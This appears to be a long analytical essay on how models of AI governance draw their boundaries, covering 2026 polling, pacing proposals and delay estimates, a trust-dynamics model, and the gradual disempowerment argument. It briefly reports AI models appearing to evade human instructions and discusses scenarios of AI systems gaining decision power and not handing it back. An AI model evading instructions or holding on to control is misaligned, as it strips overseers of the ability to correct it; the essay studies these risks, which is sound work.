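American opinion favoured a slowdown by the autumn of 2026. The polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly.

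The poll shows concern about the pace of AI across party lines, which could drive the model's balancing loop. But concern about pace isn't quite the same as grievance, and a single poll can't show that opinion responds to capability, because that would require data over time.

The next link, from opinion to policy, looks weaker. About 8 in 10 adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, while slightly under half wanted the same for competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). President Trump nevertheless resisted a slowdown because it might give China an advantage. Only 31% of adults approved of how Trump was dealing with AI, but unhappy voters had no obvious alternative. Labow reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle it well, and those who preferred one party split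 almost evenly between the two.

On 29 September, the day after the polling ended, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead and letting the companies police themselves. This looks a lot like the mechanism in the AI Safety Camp model by which voluntary commitments replace binding rules. It is too early to say whether the accord will have that effect, since a voluntary scheme can also be a first step towards a law.

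Grievance may have had more influence locally. Ortutay and Sanders note that data centres became a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections. Critics of World3 similarly argued that people fight pollution where they live. A model with one national stock of grievance would omit this local influence and so might show regulation beginning too late.

The clearest calls for a slowdown came from inside the industry. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which cited AI's drastically fast progress since roughly the summer as one reason for pacing it. That is fairly direct evidence of a link from capability to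 demands for regulation, though it comes from one person's account of their own motives.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further than the first essay, proposing a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the most advanced development. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes other passages in which Amodei says he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

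A simple lobbying loop wouldn't predict this, because in that loop the industry spends its growing wealth on resisting regulation. But Amodei also calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", so the essay doesn't contradict the model's narrower loop, in which companies lobby against pausing. He is also only one executive and doesn't speak for the whole industry. A modeller could represent the split by letting capability increase both the money for lobbying and the alarm among the people who build AI. Petillo and colleagues discuss expert alarm as a route to policy, and note that defeatism among researchers and weak protection for whistleblowers could block it.

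Anthropic also decided on its own to delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision, although pressure on the industry had grown after AI models appeared to evade human instructions. Amodei promised to extend the delay if safety hadn't improved enough by January, which makes its length partly endogenous.

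The events of 2026 support putting policy inside the boundary, but they give less support to the route the model emphasises. The most concrete restraint came from a company, without a new law, and public grievance was at most one of several causes. Trump's concern about China shows that state policy also responds to factors outside a domestic loop.

### How much a delay achieves

A response can be too weak to change the outcome much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, simulated Anthropic's six-week delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay.

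Amodei's proposed speed limit would instead make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version. Lifland gives estimates for two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

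| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

A 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 120 days, while a 42-day delay to one training run has almost no effect. The wait applies to every new model and acts on the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. So a modeller who makes policy endogenous also has to decide which flow the policy acts on, and this choice can matter as much as the strength of the response.

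The estimates all rely on the same group's modelling, so they aren't independent, and Lifland stresses that they are uncertain. The figures for the longer wait also generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, Gould and Bostock point out that the resulting delay is much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hoped pacing might provide, because researchers can continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China.

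Policy is an input in these simulations, as it is in GATE. They estimate how a rule affects capability, but not whether rising capability would lead anyone to adopt or tighten the rule. The AI Safety Camp model includes this link from capability to policy but has no measured strength for it. In the reconstruction, a single delay resembles a one-off cut in the gap. With a = 0.4 and k = 0.2, cutting the gap by 10% sets its growth back by about six months but doesn't change the growth rate. Only a change in a or k can turn runaway growth into growth that levels off.

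### If the public response weakens

In the core loops, grievance also keeps its political force no matter how capable AI becomes. This assumption would be doubtful in a model of disempowerment, because AI can weaken strikes, and a government that gets most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to angry voters.

The reconstruction can include this by making k fall as C rises. With the same starting values of a = 0.4, k = 0.6 and a gap of 1, C would rise by 2 and stop if k stayed constant. If k falls by 0.04 for each unit that C rises, C still stops, after a rise of about 2.8. If k falls by 0.06 per unit, the gap shrinks at first but never closes, and then grows again. Capability runs away even though regulation was strong enough at the start. The gap shrinks in the early years in both cases, so people could easily believe then that regulation was working.

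## A model of public trust with the AI system outside

In the AI Safety Camp model, public grievance is a single quantity for a whole country. Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, instead simulate individuals who influence one another's trust in the AI that governments use, for example to allocate healthcare or help decide criminal cases. They wanted to know when trust recovers after a controversy and when it keeps moving away from its usual level. Public opinion is therefore endogenous, but the AI isn't in the model.

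### How trust spreads and controversy builds up

The model moves forward in steps. At each step, everyone's trust changes according to this equation:

T(t+1) = AWT(t) + (I − A)T₁ + BS(t)

T lists each person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 2. W records how much attention each person pays to everyone else, so WT is the average trust each person hears from others. A contains each person's openness to influence, a, and I − A contains 1 − a, which is how strongly they hold to their inherent trust, T₁. S is the controversy each person perceives, and B contains their reaction to it, b, which is negative if controversy lowers their trust.

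For example, a person with a = 0.65, an inherent trust of 1 and b = −0.2 listens to people whose average trust is 0.6. If S is 0.5, that person's trust at the next step is 0.39 + 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.64.

Without the last term, this is the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard account of how opinions spread among people who partly stick to their own view. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) explains why opinions in the model always settle if everyone is at least somewhat stubborn and influence can travel from anyone to anyone else. Talking to others can't make trust collapse in this model, because people only move towards an average.

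Controversy builds up through a memory, H:

H(t+1) = γH(t) + αT(t) + βS(t)

S(t+1) = μ + H(t+1)

γ is the share of the memory that survives each step. Current controversy adds to the memory through β, the self-excitation, and current trust adds to it through α. μ is the baseline controversy that arises regardless of the past. The equations resemble a Hawkes process, but the model contains no individual scandals. S is the average intensity of controversy, much like the smooth incident rate in the AI Safety Camp model.

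| | Variables |
|---|---|
| Endogenous | Each person's trust, the controversy they perceive, their memory of past trust and controversy |
| Exogenous | Who influences whom, openness to influence, inherent trust, baseline controversy, the strengths α, β and b, the memory share γ |
| Omitted | AI capability, how widely governments use AI, actual harm and fairness, the state's response |

### When a disturbance dies out

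Lai and colleagues calculate the model's eigenvalues to find out whether a disturbance, such as a scandal that raises controversy above its usual level, will fade. An eigenvalue is the number by which the model multiplies a particular pattern of disturbance at each step. Every disturbance dies out if the largest eigenvalue has a size below 1, and almost any disturbance grows if its size is above 1.

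The test is easiest to apply when trust has no effect on controversy (α = 0). The network's own eigenvalues are then all below 1, and the only other eigenvalue is γ + β. With a memory of 0.5 and a self-excitation of 0.4, the largest eigenvalue is 0.9, so 35% of the extra controversy remains after ten steps. If self-excitation rises to 0.52, the extra controversy grows by 2% a step and affects trust more and more, even without feedback from trust.

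This is the threshold of the mixed model, x′ = u + (k − b)x, in another form. Self-excitation corresponds to the feedback strength k, and the fraction of memory that fades at each step, 1 − γ, corresponds to the recovery rate b.

Restoring the link from trust barely moves the threshold at the strengths that Lai and colleagues simulate. Instability begins at a self-excitation of about 0.50 when memory is 0.5, and at a memory of about 0.70 when self-excitation is 0.3, so the two sum to about 1 in both cases. In these runs, α is 0.05 and b is at most 0.05, so αb is at most 0.0025, which shifts the threshold by less than 0.01 for a typical network. The potential for collapse therefore comes mainly from the assumption that controversy generates more controversy.

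The shape of the network has just as little effect on stability. Lai and colleagues compared random networks, echo chambers and networks centred on one influential person, with γ + β = 0.85. Over 50 random draws of each, the largest eigenvalue stayed between 0.8489 and 0.8495. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that echo chambers make trust more fragile, but in the current version echo chambers mainly affect how trust differs between people. The network could matter more if memory and self-excitation were weak enough, or if the link between trust and controversy were strong enough.

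Inherent trust and baseline controversy affect the level at which trust settles, but not the eigenvalues. Trust can therefore be high and unstable, or low and stable. Suppose everyone has an inherent trust of 1 and the same openness as the person in the example above, with α = 0.2, b = −0.2 and μ = 0.1. Trust then settles at only 0.33 and returns there after any shock. Lai and colleagues call a system stable if it recovers in this way, so stability doesn't imply that people are content with the system.

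A scandal of any size can't push the model over the threshold either, because it changes trust and controversy, while the threshold depends only on numbers the modeller has fixed. Whether trust can collapse is therefore exogenous, even though trust itself is endogenous.

### The sign of one link

A stronger link between trust and controversy could matter more, and its effect would depend on its sign. If everyone reacts to controversy equally strongly, a disturbance splits into patterns, called modes, that evolve separately. Each mode has a network factor p, the share of a disturbance in trust that survives one round of social influence. Its two eigenvalues, λ, are the solutions of:

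(p − λ)(γ + β − λ) = αb

With p = 0.65 and γ + β = 0.9, the solutions are:

λ = 0.775 ± ½√(0.0625 + 4αb)

If αb = 0, the larger eigenvalue is 0.9. If αb = 0.04, it is 1.01, so disturbances grow. If αb = −0.04, the number under the root is negative, so disturbances oscillate. Both eigenvalues then have magnitude √(0.65 × 0.9 + 0.04) = 0.79, so disturbances fade faster than they would without the link.

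The table follows one unit of extra controversy through all three cases, with b = −0.2 throughout.

| α | Largest eigenvalue (size) | Fall in trust after 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| −0.2 | 1.01 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

In the top row, more trust leads to more controversy, which lowers trust. With this balancing loop, trust is back slightly above its usual level by step 20. In the bottom row, less trust leads to more controversy, which lowers trust further. This reinforcing loop makes the system unstable once αb exceeds 0.035. A balancing loop would have to be about twelve times as strong to make the system unstable, and would then cause growing swings instead of a steady decline.

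The bottom row is probably what most people would mean by a collapse of trust. The earlier version of the paper also describes in words how controversy erodes trust and low trust brings more controversy. But Lai and colleagues require α to be zero or positive, so whenever controversy lowers trust, their equations produce a balancing loop. In one experiment in the earlier version, they made every b positive, so that controversy raised trust. An eigenvalue above 1 shows that disturbances grow, but not in which direction, and beyond the threshold, trust in that run would have grown without limit. The paper nevertheless presents the result as an illustration of trust collapse.

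### Why more trust might mean more controversy

Lai and colleagues give two reasons for their choice of sign. First, Hawkes processes conventionally allow past influences only to add to the rate of events. Second, people who trust AI may pay more attention to it, and those who expect a machine to be nearly perfect may react especially strongly when it fails. Lai and colleagues say that the sign is a modelling choice and not an established fact, and that α does not separate how much people trust AI from how much attention they pay to it.

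The convention doesn't determine whether controversy rises with trust or with distrust, which depends on how people behave. Distrust, 2 − T, is also never negative on the model's scale, so a modeller could let distrust add to controversy and still follow the convention. If controversy also increased distrust, the loop would be reinforcing. Lai and colleagues correctly point out that measuring distrust instead of trust reverses both links and leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, but this only shows that the name of the variable doesn't matter.

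The evidence on that question is mixed. The Institute for Public Relations summarises an experiment about companies in a crisis, in which participants who were certain of their good opinion of the company defended it, so their attitudes fell less. A good opinion backfired among less certain participants, because they saw the crisis as a violation of their expectations. So α might be negative for some people and positive for others, but the model uses one value for everybody.

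There is better evidence that b is negative. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 participants, on failures in public services. People generalised more broadly from a failure by AI than from one by a human. This also gives some support for using a single level of trust for all government AI, since a scandal about AI in welfare payments might damage trust in AI used by the police.

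### Moving the baseline and the state inside

Lai and colleagues also tested one change to the boundary. Some controversies begin with an AI system's output, so the baseline μ may depend on how much people trust and use such systems. They let μ rise with trust, which adds another loop. At the strongest setting, this loop made the model slightly more stable, lowering the largest eigenvalue from 0.8999 to 0.8981 and the half-life of a disturbance from 6.57 steps to 6.45.

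Both eigenvalues are below 0.9, the value without any link from trust, as expected for a balancing loop. If the baseline had instead fallen as trust rose, a link of the same strength would have made the model slightly less stable. This was a good test, but it covers only one new link with one sign, and it leaves the most important assumption, constant self-excitation, unchanged.

In the earlier version, Lai and colleagues planned to add a variable for institutional intervention, such as audits and transparency rules, which would reduce self-excitation. Its effect would depend on whether controversy triggers the intervention or the user switches it on. With the invented values γ = 0.5, β = 0.6, μ = 0.1 and α = 0, controversy grows without limit. If institutions respond by lowering β by 0.1 for each unit of controversy, controversy settles at about 1.4.

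The equations are also linear, so they don't allow for responses that strengthen or weaken as a crisis develops. In the bottom row of the table, trust falls by 1.25 within 100 steps, so someone whose trust started at 1 would end up below the bottom of the scale. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that real trust probably has limits and tipping points that the model lacks. The model also leaves out random events, which could matter most near the threshold.

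### Measuring whether controversy breeds controversy

Lai and colleagues haven't yet fitted the model to data, so the values of γ and β are only illustrations. Estimating them would be difficult because a change in the baseline can look like self-excitation, as it did in Filimonov and Sornette's artificial data. In another of their tests, earlier events triggered half of all events, but the fitted share was 90% when the baseline rates before and after a change differed by 40%, and 100% when they differed by 60%.

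With a memory of 0.5, those shares correspond to a true γ + β of 0.75 and estimates of 0.95 and 1. A stable system could therefore appear to be on the verge of collapse because newspapers became more interested in AI halfway through the data. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024) repeats the warning for online conversations, which are closer to public controversy than stock trading is. A modeller can also make the opposite mistake by letting the baseline follow every rise and fall in the data, which leaves hardly anything for self-excitation to explain.

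*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests a way to reduce the problem. It uses the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection of 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports as of October 2025. The method corrects for the delay between an incident and its report, and uses Google search data to separate changes in risk from changes in public attention. A modeller could use similar data to let the baseline vary, and could also add actual harm as a separate variable.

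Lai and colleagues' model leaves out actual harm, which is a serious omission. In the model, an AI system that wrongly denies people benefits has no effect on their trust unless they perceive a controversy, and a harmless system can lose their trust through bad publicity. Lai and colleagues stress that stability neither measures nor guarantees fairness. In the model, a government could increase stability by fixing faulty systems or by making their failures harder to discover.

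### Letting developers respond to trust

Other models of trust bring the people who build AI inside the boundary. *Trust or Check?* (2026) describes a repeated game in which AI creators adapt their strategies to get more value out of users, and users decide how far to trust them. Users who trust completely expose themselves to risk, so the paper recommends keeping the cost of checking AI systems low. Too much trust may also lead creators to act in ways that later cause a scandal, which is another possible reason for α to be positive. In this case, though, the additional controversy would reflect worse AI and not just more attention.

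*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) also includes regulators, and commentators who can investigate developers or monitor the regulators. It builds on an earlier finding that effective regulation and safe development require users to base their trust in developers on how well regulators do their job. In a model like this, low trust can be useful because it puts pressure on developers. In Lai and colleagues' model, low trust has no such benefit because the AI doesn't change when people stop trusting it.

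A rise in trust may be a poor sign of people's influence. In a survey experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) found that people trusted government more when told that AI brought benefits in routine tasks than when told that humans did all the work, but felt they had less control. Drawing attention to the risks of government AI lowered both trust and the feeling of control. A model that tracks only trust would show the benefits of AI as an improvement and leave out the reduced feeling of control.

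## The gradual disempowerment argument read as a model

The gradual disempowerment argument is about people losing control over government. A model of public trust can leave that control out. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the full argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and *Position* is the version they published at a machine learning conference. They argue in words rather than equations, so anyone who wants to simulate the argument has to work out where its boundary lies.

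### Why societies serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, though imperfectly. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But the systems also depend on people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering. For over a century, about 60% of US output has gone to paying for labour. Consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, buy about 70% of that output. States depend on citizens to pay taxes and to staff offices and armies. Even harmful ideologies depend on living followers, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear.

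If AI does all the work that governments and companies now need people for, and does it better and more cheaply, people can lose influence without anyone setting out to take it from them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens, and an automated police force has no officers who might refuse an order. People might remain rich for a time through shares or state benefits and still have little say in what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and they can't afford necessities.

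The closest historical parallel in the paper is the rentier state, which relies on income from oil or similar sources and depends less on its citizens' taxes. Such states can become less answerable to their people. Norway is a counterexample, since it was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. So losing the need for taxes doesn't always end democracy, and a country's initial institutions matter. But Norway still needed people to drill the oil, run the ministries and serve in the police. AI could remove all of these needs at once, which no oil boom has done.

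### The argument as a boundary chart

| | Variables |
|---|---|
| Endogenous | Use of AI, need for people, people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, investment in human skills, AI companies' wealth, regulation, public opinion |
| Exogenous | AI capability, rivalry between firms and between states |
| Omitted | Recovery of lost influence, except as a list of proposals; any decline in public reasoning before AI |

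The chart is an interpretation, because Kulveit and colleagues don't sort their variables this way. They state most of the links directly, but a modeller has to infer the ones that would bring AI capability inside the boundary.

| Link | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|
| More capable AI leads firms, states and audiences to rely less on people | Stated |
| People lose influence over a system that needs them less | Stated |
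| Firms and states adopt AI to keep up with rivals | Stated |
| Expected automation reduces investment in human skills, which leads to more use of AI | Stated |
| AI companies use their wealth to shape laws and opinion, which makes them richer | Stated |
| States with AI influence what people believe and do, which makes resistance harder | Stated |
| Wider use of AI pays for research that makes AI more capable | Inferred |
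| People's loss of political influence weakens the limits on AI research | Inferred |

Kulveit and colleagues come close to stating the research link. They expect firms to spend more on developing AI and less on training people, but they don't include the resulting AI progress in the loop. The evidence from 2026 that AI speeds up AI research is a good reason to add it.

Some links are hard to draw because their sign can change. The paper's appendix describes influence in all six directions between the economy, culture and the state, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that none of these influences inherently favours people. A state that answers to voters can restrain companies that replace workers, which creates a balancing loop. Once the state depends on those companies, it can use the same powers to help them, and the loop becomes reinforcing. A causal loop diagram with one fixed sign on the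 arrow from the state to the companies would assume in advance whether the state restrains or helps them.

The paper uses the tobacco industry as an example of economic power spreading into politics and culture. The industry spent decades using its wealth to influence governments and public attitudes. But many governments eventually taxed and restricted tobacco, and smoking fell, so the balancing loop can dominate if people still have enough influence to make it work.

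Kulveit and colleagues also warn that using one system to repair another can move the problem. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they regain spending power but become dependent on the state. An example with invented numbers shows why the boundary matters here. Let E be the influence people have lost over the economy and G the influence they have lost over government:

E′ = 1 + 0.2G − (0.25 + r)E

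G′ = (0.2 + 1.6r)E − 0.4G

People lose one unit of economic influence to AI each year. Each kind of loss adds to the other, and people regain part of both. Redistribution, r, restores economic influence faster but makes people more dependent on the state.

| | E without redistribution | E with r = 0.25 | G without redistribution | G with r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without government | 4 | 2 | – | – |
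| Model with government | 6.7 | 5 | 3.3 | 7.5 |

The losses settle at these levels. A modeller who leaves government out would conclude that redistribution halves the damage. If the model includes government, redistribution reduces the economic loss by only a quarter and more than doubles the political loss. Redistribution would be worthwhile if the dependence were weaker. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that this kind of backfire is possible.

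### If AI progress or competition stopped

Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI improves step by step and ask what follows, without explaining what drives the improvement. In their one illustrative simulation, the share of tasks that AI can't do falls to zero within a fixed time, whatever happens to workers or voters. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

If AI stopped improving when people still did 40% of the work, firms and governments would keep installing existing AI, so people would lose more influence for some years. After that, the need for people would stop falling. Workers who do 40% of the work can still hurt an employer by striking, and a government would still want their taxes. To the extent that influence depends on being needed, disempowerment is externally driven by improvements in AI.

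Links between systems could prolong the decline in human influence after AI progress stops. For example, AI companies might use the wealth they already had to weaken labour laws. But Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate whether these links are strong enough to sustain the decline on their own. Their case for an irreversible loss also rests on recovery becoming harder. If a government can already use AI to predict and break up protests when progress stops, people may be unable to regain influence. It would therefore matter a great deal how early progress stopped.

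Kulveit and colleagues take it as given that firms compete for customers and states compete for power. But the resulting pressure to adopt AI grows as AI improves and as rivals adopt it, so the model's feedback loops affect how strong that pressure is.

Ending competition would remove fewer causes of disempowerment than ending AI progress. A government without foreign rivals might still prefer AI officials because they cost less and don't form factions, and a lonely person might still prefer an AI companion with unlimited patience. But limits on AI would be much easier to keep without competition. A country that restricts AI to protect its citizens' influence may now lose power to countries that don't, so Kulveit and colleagues expect most such limits to be stopgaps.

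### Sahoo's atrophy link

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) turns part of the argument into equations. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that compete for attention make visible crises seem more urgent than slow, serious risks. Institutions that have to respond quickly start to treat human deliberation as too slow, so they hand more decisions to AI. People then get less practice making those decisions, and their ability atrophies. That makes them worse at challenging AI, which leads to still more delegation.

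The equations move forward a year at a time:

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − α)

D(t) = f(S(t), 1/C(t))

C is people's capacity to contest and change what AI recommends, and D is the share of decisions they delegate. S, or salience, is how strongly AI amplifies attention-grabbing events. Delegation erodes capacity at a rate δ of 8% a year, and capacity falls by another 9% (α) in years when people don't use it. The function f increases as salience rises and as capacity falls, but Sahoo doesn't specify it further.

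In Sahoo's model, capacity and delegation form a reinforcing loop, while salience is an outside input. Sahoo lists the latter as a limitation, but earlier criticises standard safeguards for treating public outrage as an outside shock.

The first equation has no term for recovery, so capacity can fall or stay level but never rise. This is the case b = 0 in the mixed model, x′ = u + (k − b)x, where any feedback is enough to cause a self-reinforcing decline. With full delegation and constant disuse, 3.5% of the original capacity would remain after 18 years, which is roughly when Sahoo's simulations reach the point of no return. The simulations reach it after 40 to 50 years if δ is 3% and α is 2%, and after 8 to 12 years if both are 15%.

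All three versions reach the threshold, which Sahoo takes as a sign that the result is robust. But all three also assume that people can't rebuild capacity, and changing the speed of the losses doesn't test that assumption, which matters most. If training restored 5% of the missing capacity each year, C would settle at about 23% even with full delegation and disuse. Whether people could still take back control at that level would depend on how high the threshold is.

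The equation also conflicts with one of Sahoo's own results. In the simulation, capacity recovers when protected budgets for prevention, compulsory human deliberation and other reforms are combined. An equation with only losses can't produce a recovery, so the simulation must have included something that the equation leaves out.

The evidence for the rates is uneven. Sahoo draws on studies of outsourcing, privatisation and organisational memory, which are at least about institutions. But one source for the claim that unused cognitive skills fade by 10% to 20% a month is *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, whose title suggests the opposite.

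Sahoo also looks at US federal spending on prevention and long-term planning, which fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and didn't return to its old level when the economy recovered. If capacity fell in proportion, it shrank by about 3% a year, much less than the model's 8% for delegation alone. Most of this decline also happened before governments could have delegated much to modern AI, so it must have had another cause.

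### A boundary in time

One criticism of both papers is that they start with a society whose reasoning and institutions are still healthy. On this view, public reasoning was declining before AI became widespread, and people who already struggle to judge information will delegate more, sooner and with less resistance. The decline would then cause dependence on AI as well as result from it.

Some evidence points to an earlier decline. According to the US National Center for Education Statistics, the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Literacy is only a rough indicator of how well a society reasons, but chatbots had barely appeared by 2023, so they can't explain much of such a large change. Gilens and Page studied 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when most citizens disagree with economic elites or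 organised interests, the citizens generally lose. The claim that states already serve people fairly well therefore looks optimistic, at least on issues where ordinary voters and elites disagree.

The criticism does limited damage to Kulveit and colleagues' claim that AI threatens whatever influence people still have, because that could be true whether the influence is large or small. The criticism casts more doubt on their hope that people will notice the problem and organise in time.

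The criticism is only partly fair to Sahoo, who considers a low starting capacity and says that it leads to complete delegation, while a high one lets people keep delegation in check. But the equations support this only if institutions with enough capacity delegate nothing. If they always delegate a little, capacity eventually approaches zero from any starting point, and a higher one only delays the decline. For example, if they delegate whatever share of decisions they lack the capacity for (D = 1 − C) and never leave capacity unused, capacity takes about 45 years to fall to 10% from 80%, and about 86 years from 99%.

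A model's starting values set its boundary in time. A model that begins in 2026 takes everything that happened earlier as given, much as it does an exogenous variable. If it began in 2000 instead, the modeller would have to explain how society reached the condition it was in when AI arrived.

It also matters whether the earlier decline has ended. In the mixed model with u = 1, k = 0.4 and b = 0.5, lost influence settles at 10 whether it starts at 0 or at 5, so a decline that has ended makes no lasting difference. But if its cause still removes another 0.5 units of influence a year, the loss settles at 15, and stopping AI's push would reduce it only to 5. A modeller who left out that cause would attribute all 15 units to AI.

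A poor start can have lasting effects if the model has a threshold. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models decisions that require both shared general knowledge and knowledge of a person's own situation. Accurate AI advice gives people less reason to learn for themselves, but their learning maintains the shared knowledge. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in the model, while very accurate AI does more harm than good, and there is a tipping point at a critical stock of shared knowledge. A community that starts just above that point might fall below it after a small drop in learning that a better-informed community would survive.

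### Who is able to decide

Sahoo's C is a single number that would be hard to measure. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) instead count the groups that can settle a decision. They build on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into collective choices. A coalition is decisive if its members can together determine the outcome, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power.

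Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. They also describe three pathways by which people lose agency: people may drop out of decision-making roles (disenfranchisement), AI systems may gain decision-making power (AI enfranchisement), or AI may shape which options people get to choose from (agenda control). A hypothetical committee that decides by simple majority illustrates how each pathway would affect the count.

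| Committee | Size of minimal coalitions | Number of minimal coalitions | Number with only people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Two people leave | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Two AI systems join the original five people | 4 | 35 | 5 |
| Five people vote on a shortlist that an AI controls | 4, including the AI | 10 | 0 |

The size of the minimal coalitions alone is a poor warning sign, since they shrink when people leave and grow when AI systems join. The last row also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the decision. An analyst who looks only at the final vote would see five people and no AI, as in the first row, and would miss the AI's power over which options are voted on.

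In the model's formal end state, one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This can also happen when AI isn't in charge. A jury that must reach a unanimous verdict, for example, has just one minimal coalition, made up of all twelve jurors. To recognise a loss of human agency, an analyst also has to know who is in the coalition, which the third metric covers.

These metrics describe who can decide at a given moment, but not why that changes. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says the researchers added AI to the deciding groups, made small changes and looked at the effects. In this procedure the modeller moves the group along a pathway, so the cause of the movement is exogenous.

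Boudreaux does give reasons why the end state might be permanent. AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be expensive. The Washington Stand's commentary *When the Machine Decides* (2026) adds that the RAND report treats disenfranchisement as self-reinforcing because unused skills fade, which is also Sahoo's atrophy link. To simulate this link, a modeller would need a stock of human skill that falls when people lose their place in decisive coalitions, with lower skill making further losses more likely. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and these assessments could provide some of the data for such a stock.

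### One institution or all of civilisation

AI can be exogenous to one institution but endogenous to the world that contains it. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that a firm, market or state may experience artificial general intelligence as a sudden shock from outside, but that it is an internal development for civilisation as a whole because it comes from human choices, data and incentives.

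*Gradual Disempowerment* cites the 2010 Flash Crash as an example of instability at high speed. The crash also shows, on a smaller scale, how a model's boundary determines what counts as external. In a model of one pension fund, the sudden fall in share prices would be an external shock. A model of the whole market would need to include the trading algorithms that reacted to one another within milliseconds.

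The right boundary therefore depends on the level of analysis. If a country accounts for 2% of the world's spending on AI, halving its spending reduces the total by only 1%, so a model of that country can reasonably take AI progress as given. This partly justifies the boundary of the Australian labour-market model, although Australian firms' use of AI would still depend on Australian wages and demand. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with humanity as a whole, which does all the AI development, so a model of their argument needs to include what drives AI progress.

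Competition changes in the same way. Suppose an industry has 100 companies. One adopts AI without any pressure, another follows once one company has adopted it, a third once two have, and so on. Each follower sees the pressure as a fact about the market that it can't change. In a model of the whole industry, the pressure comes entirely from the companies' own decisions, and the first adoption leads to the other 99. But if the company that would have followed ten others waits for eleven, only ten companies ever adopt AI. Competition that looks irresistible to every company may therefore depend on a few of them, and a model that takes competition as given wouldn't show this.

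Sornette and colleagues call it naive to believe that civilisation can simply stop AI. They expect a major global transition around 2050, give or take 20 years, partly on the basis of long-run trends in population and economic growth. But extrapolating a trend can't show whether people can change it. Calling AI endogenous means only that some human decisions affect it. We need evidence to tell how much they affect it, and that evidence is harder to find for civilisation than for a single state because there is no second civilisation to compare it with.

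## How the models compare and how a boundary can be tested

The comparison includes two recent models. *System Dynamics Analysis of AI’s Socioeconomic Impact* (Moosavihaghighi, 2025) simulates AI investment, unemployment and inequality in the United States up to 2035. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) presents a causal loop diagram, not yet a simulation, of how countries compete for control of AI. The table shows where each model places the three contested variables and people's influence, and which conclusions that placement allows.

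| Model | AI capability | State policy | Public opinion | Human influence | Conclusions the boundary allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian labour market | Exogenous | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Only externally driven job losses |
| GATE | Endogenous | Exogenous | Omitted | Omitted | Self-reinforcing AI progress, but no disempowerment |
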